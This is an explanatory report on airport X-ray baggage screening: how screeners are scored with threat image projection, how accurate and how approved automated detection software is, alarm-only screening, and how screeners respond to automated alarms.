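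Buser tested 71 professional screeners for an hour on each of two days. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while the other worked without a break. Half the bags held a threat on one day, and one in eight did on the other. Screeners had more hits and more false alarms when threats were common. Their ability to tell threats from harmless items, measured by d_a, did not decline over the hour, and breaks did not affect it. But the group without breaks reported more distress.

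False alarms rose from the first 20 minutes to the second when threats were common and fell when threats were rare, even though Buser had told the screeners how common threats would be. The screeners apparently had to experience the frequency before they adjusted to it. A warning that a bomb could appear at any moment may therefore have little effect on screeners who have gone months without seeing one.

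A missed bomb has no consequences in a laboratory, so Buser then observed screeners at an airport for four months. In a room away from the checkpoint, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired. They completed 1,170 sessions, averaging 35 minutes each, and inspected about 250,000 images. Software had inserted artificial threats into more than 6,000 of the images. Another 19 screeners kept to the usual 20 minutes and reported about as much distress as the first group.

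The hit rate stayed stable over the session at low and average workloads but fell when screeners handled many images per minute. The coefficient printed for this effect has the opposite sign, probably by mistake. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez supports the paper's written description. In sessions of up to 30 minutes, it found a drop of two percentage points, and only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute.

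These results are evidence against a sharp decline at 20 minutes, but they don't justify compulsory hour-long sessions. Screeners who felt tired could stop, so the data from later minutes came disproportionately from people who still felt alert. Each session also contained only about five inserted threats, and fewer than half would have appeared after 20 minutes. Buser suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, which is close to what the screeners chose. At busy checkpoints, limiting images per minute might protect the hit rate better than limiting session length.

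Differences between screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in whether they detected an inserted threat, compared with 2% for time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport has to measure individual screeners to find out who needs more training.

### How threat image projection works

Many airports do this with threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), and Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe the procedure for cabin baggage:

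1. The software selects a bag, usually 1% to 4% of all those screened, and places a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other item at a random position in the bag's X-ray.
2. The screener inspects the X-ray as usual and presses a button if it looks suspicious.
3. If the screener presses the button in time, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the system records a hit. The screener then inspects the bag again without the inserted item, since the bag could also hold a real threat.
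4. If the time runs out, a message says that the screener missed an artificial threat, and the system records a miss.
5. If the screener presses the button when the software has inserted nothing, a message says so. Staff then search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.

The airport adds up the hits and misses, often every six months, to calculate each screener's hit rate. In the European Union, screeners whose rate falls below a minimum must take extra training. At many airports they must also pass an image test before returning to the X-ray machine. Some airports link rewards or penalties to the hit rate.

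The insertions are also supposed to counter the prevalence effect. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, says they keep officers searching by making threats seem more common. The insertions also provide feedback, as did the successful bursts in Wolfe's experiments. But an insertion rate of 1% to 4% is still in the range where laboratory volunteers missed many targets, so the benefit may be limited. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

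### How many images a fair score needs

A score based on few insertions depends heavily on luck. A screener who detects 80% of them in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 insertions, while the likely range on 100 is 72% to 88%. If the software inserts a threat into 2.9% of bags, 100 insertions take about 3,450 bags, or more than nine hours of screening at the pace in Buser's field study.

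The images also differ in difficulty. The software may show one screener a gun in an almost empty bag and another screener a gun behind a laptop. These differences even out only over many images.

Researchers measure how well scores distinguish between screeners by calculating their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

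Researchers estimate the reliability of screeners' scores by splitting each screener's results into two halves and checking whether people who score well on one half also score well on the other. Hofer and Schwaninger compared odd and even days for 333 cabin baggage screeners and found a correlation of only 0.33, even with seven months of data. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month. Almost everyone in the cabin baggage group had scored very high, so there was little difference between screeners to measure. The system for checked baggage also used more difficult images and showed complete stored bags, which kept each image's difficulty constant.

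Buser and colleagues studied a much larger set of cabin baggage data from one European airport, with about 1.2 million insertions and 728 screeners over four years. They found that a standard formula predicted how reliability grows with the number of insertions. If a certain number gives a reliability of r, then k times as many give

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In the first six months, 93 insertions gave a reliability of 0.7. Twice as many would therefore give 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. By the last six months, screeners needed many more:

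| Reliability | Insertions needed, first half-year | Insertions needed, last half-year | Screeners with too few in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 sufficient for comparing groups, for example when an airport evaluates new equipment. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory training. By that standard, most screeners at this airport had too few insertions in the last half-year to be judged fairly as individuals.

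More insertions were needed because the average hit rate had risen and screeners' scores had moved closer together. Screeners may have become more skilled, or learned to recognise the stored images. A screener with an average workload for the whole four years would have seen about 2,800 insertions, drawn from two collections of about 1,000 images each. They would have seen each image only about once but each object several times, because the collections showed every object from four angles.

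### What the score leaves out

The score doesn't separate skill from caution because it is only a hit rate. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data, screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of bags without an insertion. Some of those bags held real prohibited items, so this share isn't a false alarm rate. Many stops at cabin checkpoints are for items such as oversized liquids. To calculate sensitivity, an airport would have to record what staff found in each bag.

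Some of the images also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images. They found visible faults in 24% and implausible situations in 26%, and 34% had at least one of these problems. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where nobody could hide it. Screeners who learn to look for these problems can improve their scores without getting better at finding real weapons.

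The scores nevertheless give some indication of how well screeners detect real items. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to bring real prohibited items through the same airport's checkpoints. Screeners detected 79% of these items on average. An increase of one standard deviation in the insertion score raised the odds of detection by almost half, which would take a screener's chance of finding an item from 79% to about 85%. But Mitroff and colleagues had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the connection may not hold at every airport.

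The scores were higher than the hit rate in the covert tests. An airport can use the scores to identify weaker screeners, but a screener who scores 90% won't necessarily find 90% of real threats.

The insertions are also far more common than the threats they represent. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because if screeners can't tell the two apart, the attention kept up by artificial pistols would also help them spot a real one. But the benefit depends on how broadly screeners generalise. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, more than half the stored images showed bombs, so an artificial bomb appeared in nearly 2% of bags. Any particular object appeared in only about one bag in 8,600 (0.01%), far below the 0.15% for the rarest items in the phone game. A screener who has learned to look for wires and dense blocks in general may recognise an unfamiliar bomb that a screener who has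 learned individual pictures may miss, and the score can't be used to tell them apart.

Because nearly every weapon on the screen is artificial, screeners may also come to treat finding one as a game. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system tells them it contains no inserted threat. That message should make them more suspicious, because it means the suspicious object on the screen is really in the bag.

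### Better images and longer records

Pooling results over a year instead of six months makes individual scores more reliable, but it can hide a recent decline. Raising the insertion rate produces data faster but interrupts the screener more often. An airport could also report the margin of error with each score, so that a screener slightly below the minimum doesn't automatically count as incompetent.

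Buser and colleagues recommend checking the stored images for visible faults and replacing more of the easy ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Replacing them would spread the scores out again but also lower the average, so a manager comparing it with the previous year's could wrongly conclude that the screeners had got worse. Keeping a small, unchanged set of images for comparison would help, as long as screeners saw them too rarely to memorise them.

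Using stored images of complete bags would solve more of these problems. Staff can remove implausible images in advance and give every screener images of the same difficulty. The system can also show harmless stored bags to measure false alarms. In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger ruled out this method for cabin baggage because screeners could see the passengers and their luggage. Remote screening may remove that obstacle because screeners in a separate room can't see them.

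## Software that finds prohibited items in baggage X-rays

Screeners are more likely to miss weapons when weapons are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Software avoids this effect because it searches every X-ray image in the same way. Airports use two kinds of detection software for cabin baggage. An explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) looks for explosive materials, while an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS) looks for the shapes of objects such as knives and guns.

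### How a scanner recognises explosives

X-rays weaken as they pass through a bag. For a single uniform material,

I = I₀ × e^(−μx),

where I₀ is the intensity that enters the material, I is the intensity that comes out, x is the thickness and μ is the attenuation coefficient. As Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, explain, μ depends on the energy of the X-rays and on two properties of the material, its density and its effective atomic number. The effective atomic number is a kind of average over the chemical elements in the material.

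A flat X-ray image measures only the product of a material's attenuation coefficient, μ, and its thickness, x, added up over everything in the beam's path. If μ is 0.4 per centimetre in one material and 0.2 in another, 2 cm of the first and 4 cm of the second both let through 45% of the X-rays and look equally dark. Computed tomography (CT) distinguishes them by measuring the bag from many angles and calculating μ in each small block of its volume. The software then groups neighbouring blocks with similar values into objects and compares those values with those of known explosives.

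Measuring at two X-ray energies lets the software estimate both a material's density and its effective atomic number, because these properties affect the two measurements differently. According to *Direct reconstruction of the effective atomic number of materials*, fully reliable detection of explosives is impossible without distinguishing materials by properties like these.

Material properties are useful for detecting explosives because an explosive can have any shape. European Union rules require explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB) to detect explosives regardless of their shape, position or orientation. But some harmless goods have similar properties. *Multi-Energy Radiography Against Terrorism* gives an example of an everyday organic product and an explosive whose effective atomic numbers differ by no more than 10 to 15%. A small measurement error can make one look like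 the other, so a system that treats a wide range of values as suspicious to avoid misses will also stop many harmless bags.

### How software recognises knives and guns

Material does not reliably distinguish knives from harmless objects, because a blade and a spoon may be made of the same steel. APIDS developers instead train a neural network on labelled X-ray images of prohibited items. According to CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), most suppliers need hundreds or thousands of images for each type of item. Scanning real weapons in real bags is time-consuming, so some suppliers also paste images of weapons into images of harmless baggage.

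When the software finds a possible weapon, it usually draws a coloured box around the item on the screener's display. Most products can also name the type of item, but many don't do so by default, and few show the software's confidence. A screener may therefore see the same box for an obvious pistol and for a shape that barely passed the software's detection threshold.

The software can mistake long, pointed objects, such as a bag's metal supports, for knives. It is more likely to miss prohibited items when objects overlap or lie at an awkward angle. CT reduces both problems because the software can examine the bag's full volume, although CT images show less fine detail than 2D X-ray images.

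CASRA, a Swiss research organisation that also sells software to airports, asked ten suppliers how accurate their products were. Those that answered claimed detection rates above 80% for nearly all types of item, and often above 90%, with somewhat better results for guns than for knives. They reported false alarm rates between almost 0 and 10%. Each supplier chose its own test items, so CASRA advises against comparing their figures. The figures are also three years old, and the suppliers have a commercial interest in reporting good results.

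### What public test scores measure

Researchers outside these companies mostly test their software on public collections of X-ray images. Cani and colleagues trained and tested ten detectors on six of these collections. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which is easy to mistake for a hit rate.

To calculate mAP, researchers first decide which of the software's boxes are correct. They divide the area where the software's box and the hand-drawn box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. In the version called mAP50, a box is correct if the software labels the type of item correctly and this ratio is at least 0.5. Researchers then lower the alarm threshold step by step, so that the software finds more of the items, and average the positive predictive value over the whole range. They do this separately for each type of item, and mAP is the mean of the results.

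In the fifteen-bag example from the first section, three of the five knives scored higher than any harmless bag, so the positive predictive value is 100% at each of those three. When the software finds the fourth knife, four of six alarms are correct, and at the fifth, five of eight. The average of these five values is 0.86. An airport must choose one threshold, though, and this average doesn't show the hit rate there, which could be 60% or 100%.

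The score also depends on prevalence. Suppose there are still five knives but 10,000 harmless bags instead of ten, and the harmless bags' scores are spread the same way. Finding four knives now produces 2,000 false alarms, and finding all five produces 3,000. The average falls from 0.86 to 0.60, although the hit rate and false alarm rate are unchanged at every threshold.

Cani and colleagues obtained these results:

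| Dataset | Main contents | mAP50 of the ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | Mostly knives | 0.79–0.93 |
| SIXray | Guns, knives and tools from subway stations | 0.83–0.91 |
| PIDray | Twelve types of item, some deliberately hidden | 0.78–0.90 |
| HiXray | Electronics, liquids and lighters from an airport | 0.81–0.86 |
| CLCXray | Blades and drink containers | 0.71–0.77 |
| EDS | Everyday items on three scanners | 0.42–0.65 |

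No detector was best on all six. Three detectors with extra components designed for X-ray images did worse on average than the general-purpose detector they were built on. The components' inventors had tested them on older detectors, so an improvement reported for one detector may not carry over to another.

Scores also fell when someone had tried to hide the item. On PIDray, the detectors scored 0.83 to 0.92 on images with one prohibited item, and 0.68 to 0.80 on images with a deliberately hidden one. A test set without hidden items would therefore overstate how well the detectors protect against an attacker.

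Scores on OPIXray drop to between 0.34 and 0.43 under mAP50:95, a stricter version of the measure that also accounts for how closely the boxes fit. The drop matters less to an airport than it seems, because a loose box around a knife is still enough to make a screener look.

### Why the datasets contain so many weapons

The complete SIXray collection has 1,059,231 images, fewer than 1% of which are labelled as containing a prohibited item. But the scores in the table come from a selection of 11,401 images, nearly all of which contain a prohibited item. Images in HiXray and in EDS show more than two of the listed items on average.

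Developers need these images because a network must be trained on many images of pistols to recognise one, and a hit rate can't be measured without targets. If only 100 bags in a million held a target, as in the first section's example, researchers would have to collect ten million images to obtain 1,000 with a target. Selecting images that contain targets is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it makes most alarms correct, whereas the same software would produce mostly false alarms in real traffic.

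SIXray also shows how hard it is to label test images reliably. Researchers later re-examined the million or so images labelled harmless and found prohibited items in 2,578 of them, more than a fifth of all the images now known to contain such an item. A test using the original labels would have counted a correct detection in those 2,578 images as a false alarm.

Two other features of the datasets limit what the scores show about airports. HiXray contains no guns or knives, so a high score on it shows only that software can detect items such as power banks and water bottles. All six datasets consist of flat images, whereas both products that have so far passed the European test for APIDS work with CT scanners, so the products' accuracy could be better or worse than the public scores.

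### Accuracy on a different scanner

Scanner models differ in how they render colour, depth and texture, and wear changes the image further. These differences, which a screener may not notice, cause domain shift. The EDS dataset (short for endogenous domain shift, not explosives detection system) was made to measure the effect. Researchers train a detector on images from one of three scanners and test it on images from another.

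The low scores for EDS in the table suggest that detectors lose much of their accuracy when the scanner changes, though part of the difference from the other datasets may come from harder images. Cani and colleagues did not also train and test a detector on the same scanner, which would help separate the two effects.

*ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) used the same dataset to test a way of adapting a detector to a new scanner. Without adaptation, an older detector had an average mAP of 40%, ranging from 31% to 46% depending on which scanners it was trained and tested on. Its score for knives was only 16.5%.

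The adaptation needs images from the new scanner but no labels. One copy of the network, called the teacher, processes a lightly altered image from the new scanner. A second copy, the student, receives a heavily altered version of the same image and learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The student also keeps training on labelled images from the old scanner. The adaptation raised the average score to 56% and the score for knives to 41%. The score for umbrellas fell from 85% to 77%, so a higher average can hide a loss for one type of item.

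The size of the improvement is uncertain. Heidari and colleagues also list the scores without adaptation for each of the ten types of item, and these average 50%, not 40%, although the two averages should agree. With adaptation, the corresponding averages are 62% and 56%, so the gain is somewhere between 12 and 16 percentage points. A newer network with the same adaptation reached about 73%, but it was not tested before adaptation, so the adaptation's contribution is unknown.

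The fairest comparison keeps the program and test images the same and changes only the training images. *OneFocus* (2026) reports one for STING-BEE, a program that locates items and answers questions about X-ray images. The test images came from STCray, a dataset that *STING-BEE* (2025) describes as recorded on a single scanner model. The program had a mean average precision (mAP) of 46.5 after training on other STCray images and 38.8, about a sixth lower, after training on a different collection. Part of this loss probably comes from differences in the items and in how people packed the bags, rather than from the scanner.

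OneFocus, a newer program, scored 43.1 after training on the other collection. Its developers conclude that it has learned general principles of X-ray imaging instead of memorising features of one dataset. The result shows that it depends less on local images, but it comes from one test set, and the older program still located items better when trained on local images.

An airport should therefore ask for results on its own scanner model. Most suppliers in CASRA's survey said their software needed no special calibration after installation, which CASRA takes as a sign that it works despite variation between machines of the same model. The public tests compare different scanners, so they don't contradict this, but they give good reason to check it.

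### What European approval covers

Airports and suppliers keep most operational hit rates and false alarm rates secret because the figures could help an attacker, so outsiders have to rely on the approval process instead.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) allows airports in the European Union to install new APIDS software only if it has an "EU Stamp" or a pending one. The usual route to the stamp is a laboratory test organised by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a body of 44 states. Government test centres first run a small trial to see whether the full test is worthwhile, then measure performance against the standard, and finally explore other features that might matter at an airport.

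The regulation provides for three APIDS standards but leaves their requirements to a separate decision. ECAC (2025) classifies its performance requirements as confidential. After a test, the manufacturer hears provisional results in a meeting, with code names for the threats. The only result it receives in writing is whether the product passed. ECAC has published a list of what it tells manufacturers about most kinds of equipment, such as the detection rates for an EDSCB, but the list omits APIDS. The public therefore does not know the pass mark or exactly what the test measures.

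ECAC publishes the names of products that pass. On 28 July 2026, its APIDS list (2026) contained software from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at Standard 1. Each entry applies only to certain scanners, software versions and baggage trays. SeeTrue's software passed on two closely related CT scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan, and Smiths Detection's passed on the company's own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. Limiting entries to certain scanners makes sense because accuracy can change so much between scanners that a pass on one model is weak evidence about another.

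When a developer changes only the detection software, a test centre can run the new version on raw scans saved from an earlier full test of the same hardware. Both versions analyse the same bags, so they can be compared exactly. But the saved scans can't contain a type of weapon that appeared after the first test. Results also remain valid until the standard becomes obsolete.

SeeTrue announced in January 2026 that it had obtained "ECAC certification", and Smiths Detection announced the same in April. The official list confirms that their products passed ECAC's evaluation, but ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that this evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification. Each country's aviation security authority makes that decision and can set additional requirements. The German federal police's technology centre, for example, did so before it certified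 the Smiths Detection software, according to Airport Technology.

A pass shows that a product met a secret standard in a laboratory, but not how it performs in a busy terminal or how well screeners respond to its alarms. ECAC stresses that its tests cover only laboratory conditions, and checks after installation are a separate task.

### Certification in the United States

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs airport screening and sets its own detection standard. It works with the Transportation Security Laboratory, a government laboratory that tests screening equipment. Since June 2025 the TSA has also taken part in ECAC's testing programme, but equipment that passes ECAC's tests does not automatically receive TSA certification.

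In July 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software was the first AI product to receive TSA certification for the Analogic ConneCT scanner. The claim covers only that scanner, so other products may already have been certified for others. The company also reported installations at several airports serving World Cup host cities, in lanes for passengers the TSA had checked in advance. The announcement gives no hit rate, false alarm rate or description of the test, and it quotes only the company's chief executive. The announcement is weaker evidence than an entry on an official list such as ECAC's.

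American developers also have little official data. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* reports that the Department of Homeland Security released 250 artificial images resembling the output of TSA scanners, partly to reduce false alarms. That is a small number by the standards of the suppliers in CASRA's survey, and too small for a precise test. Even if software raised no false alarms on 250 harmless images, its actual false alarm rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 per million bags.

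### Image on alarm only

When an airport uses APIDS for image on alarm only, so that screeners see only flagged images, screening works in this way:

1. The CT scanner records the bag, and the EDSCB checks it for explosives while the APIDS checks it for other prohibited items.
2. If neither raises an alarm, the bag goes back to the passenger and no screener looks at the image.
3. If the APIDS raises an alarm, a screener examines the image and either clears the bag or sends it for a search.
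4. If the EDSCB raises an alarm, staff screen the bag again by another method, such as a search by hand.

Since April 2023, European law has allowed automated prohibited items detection software (APIDS) to analyse some baggage images without a screener viewing them. This applies to explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB), where each image must be "viewed by the screener or analysed by" APIDS. A screener must still view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. Screeners must also resolve every APIDS alarm to their own satisfaction.

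Smiths Detection says its pass at Standard 1 "clears the way for alarm-only screening". The published regulation doesn't state which of the three standards alarm-only screening requires, so the claim can't be checked against it.

In June 2026, SeeTrue announced that the TSA and the Transportation Security Laboratory had tried the method at Nashville International Airport using its software. The trial followed laboratory tests and a demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas. The announcement calls the trial a field operational assessment but gives no dates, number of bags or results. It also doesn't mention whether screeners viewed the images that caused no alarm. If they did, the trial could reveal some of the weapons the software missed. Otherwise, it could measure the time saved and the false alarms but hardly any misses.

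### A hypothetical comparison

The following figures are invented. As in the first section's example, 100 of a million bags hold a target, and the software flags 90% of the targets and 5% of the harmless bags. Suppose screeners confirm 95% of the targets it flags and, if they also view the unflagged bags, find 60% of the targets there.

| | Image on alarm only | Screeners view every image |
|---|---|---|
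| Targets the software flags | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged targets that screeners confirm | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Unflagged targets that screeners find | 0 | 6 |
| Total found | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Total missed | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Images viewed | 50,085 | 1,000,000 |

Image on alarm only removes 95% of the images from the screeners' workload but raises the number of missed targets from 8.5 to 14.5, or by about 70%. Viewing the 949,915 removed images would take about 2,600 hours at the pace of the screeners in Buser's airport study, or some 430 hours for each additional target found.

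Whether that is worth it depends on the item. Many people would accept 430 hours of work to find a gun, but few would to find a pair of scissors. An airport could also use those hours for something else, such as more searches by hand, so a full comparison would include what those searches would find.

With image on alarm only, screeners never see the targets that the software misses, so better training can't raise detection above the software's hit rate. Even if screeners confirmed every flagged target, they would find only 90 of the 100. If they confirmed 95%, the software would have to flag just over 96% of the targets to match the 91.5 found under the full arrangement.

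But 60% may be too optimistic for the unflagged bags, because targets are extremely rare among them and the items that software misses may also be hard for people to recognise. If screeners found only 20% of these targets, they would find 87.5 in total, and viewing every image would add just two targets per million bags. The 95% figure is equally uncertain, because screeners who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one may start to clear alarms too quickly.

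The comparison also assumes that the airport already has the software. Many airports still rely on screeners to recognise weapons without APIDS, and in the covert tests described earlier, screeners at one airport found 79% of the prohibited items. If software and screeners together found 85.5% of similar items, image on alarm only would improve on that. However, the tests used different items under different conditions, so a direct comparison is needed to establish whether it does.

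### Why airports need to sample unflagged bags

When screeners view every image, they find some of the items the software misses, six of the ten in the example. If a software update or a worn scanner part made the software miss most knives, screeners would soon notice knives without a box around them. Under image on alarm only, the same fault would produce fewer alarms and shorter queues, which could look like an improvement.

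An airport can restore some of this feedback by sending a random sample of unflagged images to screeners. Guns and bombs are too rare for the hit rate to be estimated from these samples, so the airport still needs planted targets for them.

Sampling works better for common prohibited items. Suppose that 2,000 of a million bags hold forbidden scissors or tools, and that the software again flags 90% of these bags. A 5% sample of the unflagged bags would contain about ten of the 200 it missed, and screeners who find 60% of them would discover six. If the software's hit rate fell to 50%, the sample would contain about 50, and screeners would discover about 30. An increase that large is very unlikely to be chance. Screeners would view about 47,000 sampled images and 52,000 flagged ones, together only about a tenth of all images.

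A fault may affect the detection of only scissors or only guns. But changes in the scanner or its settings often affect the whole image, so a rise in missed scissors is a good reason to test gun detection as well.

The airport could also select extra images with scores just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. These would help developers find the software's weak points, but the airport would have to keep them separate from the random sample, because including them would make the software look worse than it is.

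Even a random sample understates the number of misses, because screeners also overlook some of the items the software missed. If they find six items in a 5% sample, multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 120 misses, when the true number in the example is 200. To correct this, the airport could use threat image projection to measure what share of scissors and tools the screeners find in the sampled X-rays. If they find 60%, dividing 120 by 0.6 gives 200. The estimate would still be too low if screeners find the inserted images more easily than real items.

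## How screeners perform with automated alarms

The comparison of screening arrangements in the previous section assumed that screeners confirm 95% of the targets that software flags. In experiments, professional screeners confirmed only about half of the correct alarms for some kinds of explosive threat. They also missed more knives when the software marked a harmless object elsewhere in the same bag. Swiss researchers working with the psychologist Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, ran most of these experiments. The experiments mainly test the red rectangles that an EDSCB uses to mark possible explosives.

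### Compliance and reliance in practice

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 certified screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 X-ray images. In 48 of the images, an electronic device such as a notebook computer or a kettle concealed a bomb, gun or knife. One group saw the devices in separate trays without any help from software, a second saw them in trays with software marks, and a third saw them inside packed bags with software marks.

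The simulated EDSCB marked 12 of the 16 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and 34 harmless images. It judged about 90% of all images correctly, but only 26% of its alarms were correct. Compliance (confirming alarms) and reliance (accepting unmarked images as safe) are more informative when they distinguish cases in which the software was right from those in which it was wrong:

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
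|---|---|---|
| Compliance with correct alarms | 58% | 46% |
| Compliance with false alarms | 13% | 8% |
| Reliance when the software had missed a bomb | 60% | 82% |
| Reliance when the image was harmless | 91% | 97% |

A perfect screener would score 100% in the top and bottom rows and 0% in the middle two. These screeners dismissed most of the false alarms, so they weren't following the software blindly. But they also dismissed 42% of the correct alarms in trays and 54% in bags, and they overlooked most of the bombs the software hadn't marked.

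Screeners found a higher share of correctly marked bombs than unmarked ones, at 58% against 40% in trays and 46% against 18% in bags. A mark gives the screener a place to look and a reason to be suspicious. The size of the benefit of marking is uncertain because each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, which may have been harder to recognise than the marked ones.

Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the software. That is plausible, but bombs inside electronics are hard to see anyway. If over-reliance were the cause, screeners with the software would miss more of the bombs it leaves unmarked than screeners without it. The published results don't show whether they did, because the group without software saw only trays and the comparison combines marked and unmarked bombs.

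Screeners may comply less with alarms on packed bags because they are more reluctant to confirm alarms, more than because they recognise threats less well. The d′ for telling correct alarms from false ones, calculated from the group averages, is about 1.3 for both trays and bags, but screeners who viewed packed bags confirmed fewer alarms of both kinds. The estimate is rough, but if it is right, a rule about when to send a bag for a search could help more than further training in recognising bombs.

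Screeners also answered a questionnaire about their trust in the software. Their answers did not correlate significantly with compliance or reliance, so an airport can't learn how its screeners use alarms by asking how much they trust the software.

### When people lower the software's hit rate

How many bombs a screener and an EDSCB find together depends on the software's own hit rate (a), the share of correct alarms that the screener confirms (c) and the share of unmarked bombs that the screener finds (u):

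joint hit rate = a × c + (1 − a) × u

The overall hit rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 54%, for the devices in trays and 39% for those in bags. The software alone marked 75%. Of every 100 bombs in bags, the software marked 75, but screeners dismissed about 40 of these and found only about five of the 25 unmarked bombs. Screeners improve on the software's hit rate only if the unmarked targets they find outnumber the marked ones they dismiss.

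Screeners spotted most of the bombs that the software missed when the bombs were easier to recognise. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave screeners a simulated EDSCB with the same hit rate of 75%. The bombs had the wires, detonators and power sources that trained screeners learn to look for, and screeners and software together found 90% to 93% of them. The analysis covers 99 participants, although the abstract gives 112 and the list of highlights 115.

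Human review can therefore improve or worsen detection by the same software, depending on the item. An airport that measured a single hit rate for all explosives could overlook a large drop in detection of the most difficult ones.

Experience also affects how much screeners benefit from automated alarms. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) tested screeners from two airports. The experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the EDSCB improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year on the job improved substantially at detecting both. The two groups also differed in their familiarity with automated aids, so experience may not be the only reason.

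Chavaillaz and colleagues found a similar difference between 30 certified screeners and 31 students who searched for guns and knives. The software's marks helped the students but did not measurably help the screeners. The screeners still followed the software more often than the students did, with higher compliance (76% versus 58%) and reliance (96% versus 88%). The simulated software never missed a weapon, so high reliance carried no penalty, and the experiment could not show whether the screeners would have noticed a miss.

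### How false alarms lead screeners to dismiss correct ones

A low threshold lets software find more targets, but the extra false alarms may teach screeners that alarms are usually wrong. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, studied it with 122 screeners and three simulated settings of EDSCB. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) gives the results:

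| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms correct | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| High threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Low threshold, active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The low and high thresholds correspond to nearly the same d′, about 1.9, so they represent equally capable software that differs in how readily it raises an alarm. Compliance closely followed the share of alarms that were correct.

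This match is weaker evidence of a cry-wolf effect than it seems. Screeners who could perfectly tell correct alarms from false ones would confirm 30% of alarms when 30% are correct and 50% when 50% are correct. Overall compliance therefore rises with the share of correct alarms even if false alarms don't affect how screeners treat correct ones.

The dismissal of correct alarms is better evidence that frequent false alarms affect how screeners respond. With the low threshold, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives, which are blocks of explosive without wires or a detonator. An attacker could assemble these into a bomb after the checkpoint. On an X-ray they often look like harmless organic material, so screeners may have dismissed the alarms because they saw nothing wrong. But CASRA reports that screeners ignored correct alarms especially often with the low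 threshold, which supports the view that frequent false alarms contributed.

Human review still helped. The low threshold produced four times as many false alarms as the high one, but screeners cleared most of them, and the share of harmless bags they called suspicious was similar in all three settings. They also confirmed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't dismissing alarms at random.

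The problem is probably worse at a real checkpoint. The rates in the table imply that explosives appeared in roughly 8% to 9% of the experiment's images. CASRA estimates that simulated explosives, including those from threat image projection and covert tests, appear in 1% to 2% of images at airports. At 1%, about 4% of alarms would be correct with the low threshold and 11% with the high one. If screeners do learn from false alarms to dismiss correct ones, airport screeners have far more opportunity to learn this than screeners in the experiment did.

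CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of the alarms are correct, screeners should have clear instructions to send every marked bag for a search. Fewer than half are correct at practically every airport. Even if 1% of images contained explosives and the hit rate were 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be correct.

### A mark in the wrong place

An EDSCB may draw a rectangle around a harmless bar of chocolate in a bag that also holds a knife. Researchers call this a miscue. It is an ordinary false alarm for the software, which is not designed to detect knives, but it is more dangerous than a false alarm on a harmless bag because the rectangle draws the screener's attention away from the knife.

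The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues measured the effect. Each screener judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The software correctly marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms in every group, but the placement of the false alarms varied. In one group, they were all on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife, but marked the wrong place. A third group had half of each.

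The detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower among screeners who saw some wrong marks on bags with weapons than among those whose wrong marks were all on harmless bags. The first group also found fewer guns, which have a more familiar shape, but the difference was smaller. Bomb detection did not differ significantly between groups.

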